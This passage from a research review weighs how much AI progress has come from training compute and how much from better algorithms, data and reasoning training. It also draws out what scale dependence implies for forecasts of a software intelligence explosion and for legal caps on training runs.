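Here k is the slope for a model with N parameters, Kmax is the steepest possible slope and N0 is the size at which a model reaches half that slope. The benefit of increasing model size therefore levels off, and it had begun to do so at about 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because each of its training steps took less compute. Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters followed the same formula.

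Tan and colleagues' law sets no minimum error rate above zero, so it describes how fast models learn but can't show whether larger models would eventually perform better. The gains were also narrow. Training on mathematics hardly improved performance in programming or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

Shen and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining as well as model size in chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning also improved performance more in models that had seen more pretraining data, while model size had a weaker effect. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

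They repeated part of the test on mathematical text, using 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Again, versions with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it. This is the best evidence that the two kinds of training strengthen each other, but the models are tiny by current standards. The pattern was also weaker on easy puzzles, where strong models had little room to improve.

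Neither experiment shows how the compute-equivalent gain changes with scale. A gain of ten percentage points might take more pretraining compute to match for one model than for another, depending on how steeply the score rises with pretraining alone. Forethought adds that the main benefit of reinforcement learning may be better performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, for which nobody has proposed a clear measure.

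### What the move to reasoning models was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) estimates a compute-equivalent gain, though for only a few models. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which was probably derived from it. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks, and a similar comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. That is on the boundary between a moderate and a substantial gain, and the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute.

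The figure for training includes some of the gain from thinking time. Ho and Berg estimate from the Claude models that roughly half of the gain came from reasoning training and half from extended thinking. Since the two factors multiply, each would contribute a factor of about 3 to a tenfold gain. But even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the half attributed to training also includes some extra thinking. This makes the split easier to reconcile with Ord's view that most of the improvement came from longer reasoning.

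The estimate is also rough because OpenAI and Anthropic had not confirmed which models were built on which, and because the method does not account for other improvements made in the meantime. The gain also varied by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on competition mathematics as on the science questions, and reasoning gave essentially no benefit on about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked.

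Later studies measure progress against time instead of compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to write working code without other tools, showed no acceleration.

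On Epoch AI's general capabilities index, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A fixed tenfold gain would have raised scores once and then left both groups improving at the same rate, so the widening gap suggests that reasoning has become more valuable since Ho and Berg's estimate. It is unclear how much of that growth came from more compute, because developers also improved their reinforcement learning recipes and lengthened the models' thinking over the same period.

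## How much past progress came from compute and how much from design

Between 2012 and 2023, developers of language models both increased their training compute and improved their designs. To separate the two contributions, researchers have either fitted a trend to published results or measured individual design changes and combined the gains. The fitted trend implies that better designs cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 22,000. The combined measurements give a factor of about 3,360, and most of that gain appears only at large compute budgets.

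### Fitting a trend to published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and added time. A model with N parameters and D training tokens, published in year Y, performs like an older model with more of both:

N_eff = N·e^(p(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D·e^(q(Y − Y0))

Y0 is a reference year, and p and q are the yearly rates at which designs improve in their use of parameters and text, respectively. The loss is A/N_eff^a + B/D_eff^b. Most versions of the formula have no constant term for a minimum loss, because the data could not determine its value and adding it hardly changed the result. Since compute is about 6ND, compute efficiency grows at the rate p + q. For example, if the parameters and tokens needed for a given loss each halve every 16 months, the compute needed halves every 8 months.

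Ho and colleagues collected results for over 400 models on three long-established test sets, two made of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. For 231 models, they had the loss, publication date, size and amount of training text that the formula requires. They kept at most three models per paper so that papers with many similar models would not dominate, which removed about 50 models. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, and the version they chose explained about 91% of the variation.

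In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the corresponding total gain at 22,000-fold, which would take 9.6 years at one halving every 8 months. Over the same period, the gain would be only about 300-fold with a halving every 14 months and nearly 9 million-fold with a halving every 5 months, so the 22,000-fold estimate is very uncertain.

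Compute contributed more than design. It grew by about seven orders of magnitude, while efficiency grew by 4.3, so compute accounts for 62% of the combined increase on a logarithmic scale.

The formula assumes that all design progress is scale-invariant, meaning that each year's progress multiplies N and D by the same factor for small models and large ones. Ho and colleagues also tried three versions in which the scaling exponents could differ or change over time, and these predicted the left-out results nearly as well. The published results are therefore compatible with gains that grow with scale, and the fit doesn't determine how much of the 22,000-fold gain was available to someone training a small model.

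### When compute and efficiency rise together

A fit of this kind works best if models differ in compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of their designs. But developers choose how much compute to use, and compute and efficiency rose together. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, argues that this biases the estimate. If developers with better designs also use more compute, the fitted exponent for compute includes some of the effect of their designs and is too high. If they use better designs to save compute, the exponent is too low and the time trend is too steep. Gundlach and colleagues report that correcting for the bias may lower the estimate by a factor of about ten.

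A small error in the exponent would do this. Seven orders of magnitude from compute and 4.3 from design add up to 11.3 orders of effective compute. If the true exponent were 10% higher than the fitted one, 10.3 orders would produce the same fall in loss. Compute would still account for seven of them, leaving 3.3 for design, or about 2,000-fold. If the true exponent were 10% lower, the gain from design would be about 400,000-fold. This calculation treats loss as a function of compute alone, which simplifies the formula, but it shows why observational data give such a loose estimate.

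### Building the total from measured parts

Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by running experiments. They extended their fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers to a 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and added estimates from other papers for the changes they had not tested.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using the 2020 rule for splitting compute | 352 times | 72% |
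| 2020 rule to 2022 rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Newer transformer components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The first two changes are scale-dependent, and together they make up 88% of the total. On this account, progress came mainly from one new architecture, with long periods of small refinements before and after it. A formula with a constant yearly rate can't represent such jumps.

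The total is uncertain. The first version of the paper gave 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. Both figures, and Ho and colleagues' 22,000, lie well inside the range of 485 to 35,860 from the sensitivity test on the exponents.

The remaining 6.5-fold gap between the two methods may come partly from improvements that Gundlach and colleagues left out. They found estimates of up to 3-fold for better data and 1.68-fold for better tokenisers, but considered them too uncertain to include. Including both would raise the total to about 17,000.

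The size of the total also depends on which design's budget the comparison starts from. According to the published curves, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match an old-style transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This is close to the combined gain of about 1,300 times from the two scale-dependent changes, so the totals seem to start from the newer design's budget. The LSTM would need nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 100 million times as much as any LSTM in the experiments used. If the LSTM is the one trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an old-style transformer could match it with about 230 times less compute. The smaller figure is the right one for estimating how much compute the transformer saves a developer with a given budget.

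Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the design changes together may give only a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold gain from hardware over a decade if its efficiency doubled every two years. Their small-scale tests gave 7.9-fold. Even with the highest outside estimates for mixture-of-experts, data and tokenisers, the figure rises only to about 76-fold.

We can use these figures to divide up the progress from an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP to a 2023 model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. We measure each model by the compute that an LSTM would need to reach the same loss.

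| Source of progress | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| More compute, keeping the LSTM | 1,300,000 times | 63% |
| Better design, keeping the budget at 10^16 FLOP | 20 times | 14% |
| Extra gain from having both | about 170 times | 23% |

The 170-fold gain needed both the new designs and the larger compute budgets, so the data give no reason to assign it to one rather than the other. Design's share is 37% if we assign all of the gain to design, and 14% if we assign it all to compute.

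In other areas of computing, too, better algorithms often matter more for larger problems. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sherry and Thompson that found this in a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms. They add that many of the families barely improved, while others improved enormously.

### The same models, 63% a year or none

When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of design progress depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that keep the same design but use more compute each year. In the table below, compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models. The growth rates come from their work, but the starting 1,000-fold gain over the LSTM is invented.

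| Year | Compute, relative to the start | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 17 | 2,660 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 69 | 4,330 times | 2 times |

Nobody invents anything during these three years, yet efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, though not when measured against dense transformers. The gain over the LSTM rises only because the LSTM has a smaller scaling exponent.

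Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% rate is how quickly an obsolete design is falling behind. A developer who already trains mixture-of-experts models gets no benefit from it beyond what the added compute provides anyway.

The rate of exactly zero depends on treating the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of 2. If the gain instead grows by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, as Tian and colleagues' formula implies, the models would improve by about 15% a year relative to dense transformers. This rate is still far below 63%, and the improvement also comes from added compute alone.

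For the same reason, a halving time of 8 months doesn't mean that researchers halved the compute needed every 8 months at every budget. The models Ho and colleagues studied generally used more compute each year, so a single improvement that always saved more compute at large scale could look like a series of new ones.

### Better models or better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. Data are harder to study than architecture because a dataset that resembles the test text has an advantage.

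A direct way to compare progress in hardware and algorithms is to run new algorithms on old computers and old algorithms on new ones. Ho and colleagues describe an example from SAT solving, the task of finding values that make a logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on modern computers. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so better algorithms helped about as much as better hardware over those twenty years.

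Patel and Han (September 2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, applied this approach to language models. They combined model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, including old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data, using a budget of 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave the same improvement as 12.0 times the compute, and better models the same as 3.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore account for about two thirds of the improvement.

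The figure of 3.7 for models agrees fairly well with the ablations. The largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the move from LSTMs to transformers, had already happened by 2019. At 10^19 FLOP, their formula also gives almost no gain from the 2022 rule for splitting compute. The remaining gains come from newer transformer components, which give a gain of 1.33 to 2.7 times, and mixture-of-experts, which they estimate at about 2 times. Multiplying these gives a range of 2.7 to 5.4 times.

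The figure for data is much higher than the limit of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues considered. But their study ended in 2023, before the release of the carefully filtered dataset whose creators reported a tenfold gain.

If the two gains multiply, designs improved about 44-fold in six years at a fixed budget of 10^19 FLOP, or 1.9-fold a year. This is more than the 20-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2012 to 2023 at 10^16 FLOP. Their conclusion that design progress is slow at small scale may therefore hold for architectures and training methods but not for data.

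Patel and Han caution that results at this scale may not carry over to the largest training runs. Chinchilla, trained in 2022, used about 60,000 times as much compute. Two earlier findings suggest that data's share would be smaller at that scale. The gain from mixture-of-experts probably grows with scale, and strict filtering loses its advantage when a developer starts to run out of text. But newer datasets differ from older ones in more than filtering, so this is only a guess about the direction of the change.

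### The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

The historical studies end in 2023 or 2025. The main public evidence on more recent progress is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports models' losses on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to these losses by release date, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

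If the design stayed fixed and compute grew steadily, the loss would fall by less each year. The acceleration must therefore come from faster growth in compute, better designs or a change in how the loss was measured.

We can estimate how much compute growth each slope would require if the design stayed the same. The estimate depends on the scaling exponent and on the loss floor for OpenAI's code, which is unknown. The table starts from a loss of 0.90 and uses two exponents measured on other text.

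| Assumed floor | Exponent | Yearly compute growth needed before February 2026 | Yearly compute growth needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.154 | 1.2 times | 5 times |
| 0.2 | 0.093 | 1.4 times | 15 times |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 1.4 times | 25 times |
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 1.8 times | 200 times |

The earlier rate is surprisingly low. Notable models' compute grew 4.1-fold a year, and better designs should have added to that, yet OpenAI's losses fell as if compute and design together gave less than a twofold gain each year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

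After February 2026, the required growth is above 4.1-fold in all four rows, but the range of 5-fold to 200-fold is too wide to help much in dividing the gain between compute and design. A slightly larger increase in compute than usual could explain the whole gain at the low end, while the high end would almost certainly require better designs as well.

OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. It does not say how much came from research and how much from compute.

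gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation along the same lines. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power in quick succession. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a large training run of three to four months. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

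If gw is right, the steep line shows when OpenAI used its design improvements, which may be long after researchers discovered them. The slope since February would then overstate how fast designs were improving in 2026, and the flat line before it would understate earlier progress. The average slope over the whole period would be a better estimate for both periods.

Measurement errors, which Ord suspects, may also have shaped the curve. According to thezvi, OpenAI admits that its test set is small. A change of tokeniser could also cause a large error. If GPT-4o's tokeniser cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens than GPT-4's, the uncorrected loss per token would rise by about 0.045 with no change in how well the model predicts, enough to cancel two years of progress at the earlier rate. Such an error could make the earlier line too flat and the ratio of 7.1 too high. It could produce the fall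 after February 2026 only if OpenAI changed its tokeniser or test again.

The mix of training text may also affect the result. A model trained on more code should predict code better, even if it improves less on everything else. OpenAI similarly says that its oldest models' predictions of code are a poor guide to their general abilities because of what they trained on. Changing the mix would count as a design change, but it could affect this test more than it affects performance elsewhere.

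### Anthropic's faster progress

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also studied progress at Anthropic, with much better access to internal information. Over eleven weeks, its staff examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

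The main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the ratio were 1.3 or 3.

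According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The finding is therefore better evidence about design than OpenAI's losses are. Compute may still have contributed, since it could have kept growing at its old rate and producing the same gains.

If compute's contribution stayed the same, everything else must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. If compute and design each produced half of the earlier progress, then design's contribution rose from 0.5 to 1.4, or 2.8 times, as total progress rose from 1 to 1.9. If design produced only a third of the earlier progress, its contribution grew 3.7 times. These figures assume that the two contributions add together, which is not true of a design whose gain grows with scale. "Design" here also has to include post-training, because the index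 measures finished models.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The gains could still come from design, because AI would help mainly by letting researchers find and test improvements faster. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

The forum post *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning is one factor in the acceleration of model improvement. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change until late 2025. Each company had a single speed-up of similar size, so Anthropic's could be the same shift about a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because AI agents were still too weak in 2024. If both speed-ups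 came from reinforcement learning, much of the acceleration would come from adding a new stage of training and then scaling it up, which combines a design change with extra compute.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so some of the jump could be due to scale. thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the jump could explain the whole change if only public models are counted, but the unreleased models that METR included make this unlikely.

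According to Infobae, METR warns that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP for training, and many used far less. That is less than a tenth of the 10^27 FLOP that OpenAI's training runs would have reached in 2025 on their old trend. Strong models evidently did not require a run of that size, but the comparison can't show whether better pretraining, data or reinforcement learning made up the difference.

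METR may know more about the split between compute and design than it could publish. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* says that Anthropic removed the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms from the report. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

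## What the interaction implies for forecasts

Many forecasts of AI assume that designs will keep improving at a steady yearly rate, whatever happens to compute. But electricity, chip supply, money or regulation could stop training runs from growing, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that design progress might then slow substantially too. Their argument has three premises:

1. Most past design gains grew with compute.
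2. Future gains will resemble past ones.
3. Researchers need large training runs to find such gains.

### Did past gains depend on growing compute?

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they reconstructed to scale-dependent changes. Using an earlier version of their figures, Forethought estimated that better designs cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025 if the compute budget grew as it did historically, but by only 155 if it stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At the fixed budget, the compute needed halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold reduction came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which developers can do only once.

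These figures suggest that progress was slow at small budgets, but they don't show that it slows when a large budget stops growing. A design's gain depends on the size of the budget, not on whether it is still growing. A developer with a constant budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP from 2012 onwards would still have had the full benefit, at that budget, of every design invented by 2023. A freeze would remove only the extra lead that existing designs gain over older ones as compute grows, and that lead saves no further compute for a developer who has already switched. The practical effect of a freeze therefore depends mostly on how many new designs researchers would keep finding.

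Nearly all of this evidence also concerns pretraining loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises the same question about ability, namely whether design progress adds more of it at a large fixed budget than at a small one. Answering it would take up-to-date models trained at very different budgets, and the paper leaves this for future work.

### Would researchers look for different designs?

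*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found designs suited to large scale because compute was growing. They had little reason to look for designs that needed far more compute than anyone would soon have, and no way to test them. If researchers expected compute to stay fixed for a long time, they might look for designs that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift in research directed technical change.

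Kim and colleagues treated text as the scarce resource, fixing it at 200 million tokens, and found a training recipe worth about five times as much data. Patel and Han also found rapid progress in their comparison at 10^19 FLOP, mainly from better data.

Cunningham and colleagues mention a longer record, in which the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They attribute the fall to algorithms, but training time also depends on the chips used, so better hardware may explain part of the fall.

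There may be few small-scale improvements to find, even when researchers have an incentive to look for them. Researchers without much money have always had this incentive, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate only a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP over about a decade. But the best-funded laboratories were mostly working on larger models, so nobody has seen what they could do if they concentrated on a fixed compute budget. The historical pattern is therefore reasonable evidence about the first years of an unexpected freeze in compute, but much weaker evidence about a long freeze.

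### How much compute does discovery take?

Josephson, who worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

Researchers first found the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, which are among the best-known design advances, in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP. One modern AI chip can perform that much computation in less than a day. This suggests that finding better designs does not always require large experiments, though developing the versions in use today may have taken more compute.

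Josephson's main example of an innovation that does little for small models is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer uses to compare tokens. But it helps mainly when a model generates text, so training loss doesn't capture most of its benefit. Engineers can also calculate how much memory it would save in a large model without training one.

Gundlach and colleagues reply, in effect, that researchers can find a design without recognising its importance. A scale-dependent design may look only modestly useful in a small experiment, and some designs might even worsen results. The 2022 rule for dividing compute illustrates this, because its gain at 10^18 FLOP was small enough for a researcher to dismiss as noise. The transformer is a poor example, because it needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute even in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparisons.

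But Porian and colleagues later recovered that rule from runs of less than 10^20 FLOP each. A gain that grows with scale does not greatly hinder forecasting if researchers can measure it at several small sizes and extrapolate. Forecasting is harder when the gain grows irregularly or starts growing only at large scale. Famous advances may also be a misleading sample, because large gains are easier to notice in small tests than minor ones.

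Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute discovery has taken. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. These are some of the estimates:

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) |
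|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| 2022 rule for dividing compute | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they only carry out the same arithmetic more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Among the rest, compute use grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If regulators had limited researchers to the training compute of GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, about half the innovations would still have been possible.

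The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They leave out failed experiments, earlier research and later tests at larger scale, so the true totals are higher. But researchers tend to use whatever compute they have, and could probably have managed with less. Barnett expects that a shortage of compute would make them stop unpromising experiments sooner and choose different problems.

The compute needed to discover an innovation has grown 2.5-fold a year, while the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold, so discovery has required less and less compute relative to the largest runs. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation that needs training runs would take about 10^24 FLOP, still 10 to 100 times less than the largest training runs of 2025. A laboratory whose compute stopped growing at the 2025 level could therefore run many such experiments.

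Josephson describes a related exchange with Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs worldwide are close to the largest size. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. This explains why laboratories with many chips have an advantage in research, but it is weaker support for the prediction of a sharp slowdown, because those laboratories would keep their chips in a freeze.

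The claim that discovering better designs requires large runs is the weakest part of the argument. This claim would matter most if available compute fell, or if the benefits of the next important designs appeared only in runs larger than any yet attempted.

### Two models of how algorithms and compute combine

Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas for the ability of an AI system:

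ability = A × T

ability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. In the first formula, better algorithms help equally at every scale. The second is a deliberately extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as there is compute to use them.

Suppose A and T both start at 100, and algorithms then improve 100-fold while compute stays fixed. The last two rows show what happens if compute later grows too.

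| A | T | Ability under A × T | Ability under min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

At fixed compute, the 100-fold improvement in algorithms raises ability 100-fold under the first formula and not at all under the second. When compute grows again, each tenfold increase raises ability 10-fold under the first formula but 100-fold under the second, because it also lets the better algorithms take effect. By the last row, both formulas give the same ability.

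The result depends on the starting point. If A had started at 1 when T was 100, improving algorithms 100-fold would have raised ability 100-fold under both formulas. If A had started at 10, the same improvement would have raised ability only 10-fold under the second formula, and further improvement would have achieved nothing without more compute. This kind of scale dependence therefore allows rapid progress at fixed compute as long as algorithms lag behind the available compute.

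Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach and colleagues' results conclusively refute A × T. That is a strong conclusion to draw from very small models and a single-layer LSTM, although the evidence on mixture-of-experts also suggests that gains grow with scale. The second formula fits the data less well. Even at the smallest budgets in those experiments, the transformer's advantage was equivalent to having several times the compute, whereas a design limited entirely by compute would have had no advantage. The truth is probably between the two formulas, but nobody has measured how much further current algorithms could improve without larger training runs.

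### A software-only acceleration

In a software-only acceleration, AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms produce more capable systems, and those systems do better research, all with the same stock of chips. A fast version is often called a software intelligence explosion. Whether progress would speed up or slow to a stop depends on how strongly each round of improvement contributes to the next.

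Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to make a rough estimate of how much each index point must raise research effort for the process to sustain itself. They start from figures that suggest research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort has gone with a 1% increase in efficiency. Across models, a 1% increase in compute adds about 0.065 points to the index, and they assume that a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency adds the same. For one extra point to lead to at least one more, it would have to raise research effort by about 15%, since 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1.

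The estimated productivity gain is about 9% per point of model capability. This is based on Anthropic staff reporting that Claude made them four times as productive, after Claude models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was uncertain. At 9%, a gain of one point leads to about 0.6 of another, so progress would not accelerate without more people or chips. The fourfold figure is probably too high. But the benefit per point seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 could understate the benefit of the newest models.

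Scale dependence makes the condition harder to meet. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the case where algorithmic progress is half as fast at constant training compute. This would halve r, the parameter Forethought uses to judge whether progress would accelerate, and "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". In the calculation above, it would raise the threshold from 15% to about 31%, and at 9% each point would lead to only another 0.3 of a point.

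In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought argues that scale dependence could also make an acceleration more likely. Each increase in compute may make new kinds of design worthwhile, so past progress at small budgets may be a poor guide to what researchers could find at large ones. If an acceleration began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, many algorithms might be available that are of no use at 10^27. Forethought compares this to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do calculations that no other primate can.

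The argument for a slower acceleration is better supported than the argument for a faster one. It uses measured differences between small and large budgets, although the measurements come from far smaller models than today's. The argument for a faster acceleration gives a reason to distrust those measurements but no evidence that the undiscovered designs exist, so it should widen the range of a forecast more than it raises the central estimate. It also implies that the start date matters, because an acceleration soon after a large increase in compute would have more unexplored designs to draw on than one after years at the same scale.

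A software-only acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training has two necessary processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute used by that process, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with architectures, which take more compute to check. If the most valuable designs are architectures that need large tests, AI could quickly use up the easy improvements and then have to wait for experiments. AI agents' results on the NanoGPT speedrun levelled off early, which is consistent with this, though the speedrun is one narrow task.

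Experiments already take up most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Much more capable AI researchers might use the remaining 90% better by choosing more informative experiments. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra research labour can replace experimental compute, but the results are inconclusive.

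### A legal limit on training runs

Scale dependence affects proposals to restrain AI by limiting the size of training runs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system in which governments ban runs above a set amount of compute. They enforce the ban by moving large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, tracking the production of new chips, and letting other countries check their compliance.

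Better algorithms gradually undermine such a cap. A dangerous model may come to need less compute than the cap allows, and eventually so little that someone could train it on a group of chips too small to monitor. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would therefore probably have to restrict some research as well.

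Forethought discusses a proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP on training runs and argues that scale dependence weakens the case for also restricting research, because the cap itself would keep many improvements from taking effect. The table shows how long it would take before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match what a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP achieves with today's algorithms. Halving the speed of progress means taking the square root of the yearly factor.

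| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time at the full rate | Time at half the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 years | 10 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

If algorithms improve at the slower rate, the difference could determine whether a cap stays useful for a decade. If they improve at the faster rate, a cap would soon become ineffective even with progress at half speed. The disagreement about how fast algorithms improve therefore matters more than the correction for scale dependence.

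Halving is also only an illustration, because Forethought estimated it for a budget of 10^18 FLOP, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow a million times as much. More designs are useful at that scale, so the slowdown could be smaller. A cap on single training runs also wouldn't stop a laboratory from running many experiments below it, and would give the laboratory a strong reason to look for designs that work well there. Developers could also run existing models for longer on each problem, which takes no training compute.

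Limits on research compute would have to be very strict to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett's 2025 study concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to do so, since about half of the innovations it examined could have been developed under a limit of eight H100s. It draws the same conclusion about export controls, because rival countries already have enough chips for this kind of research.

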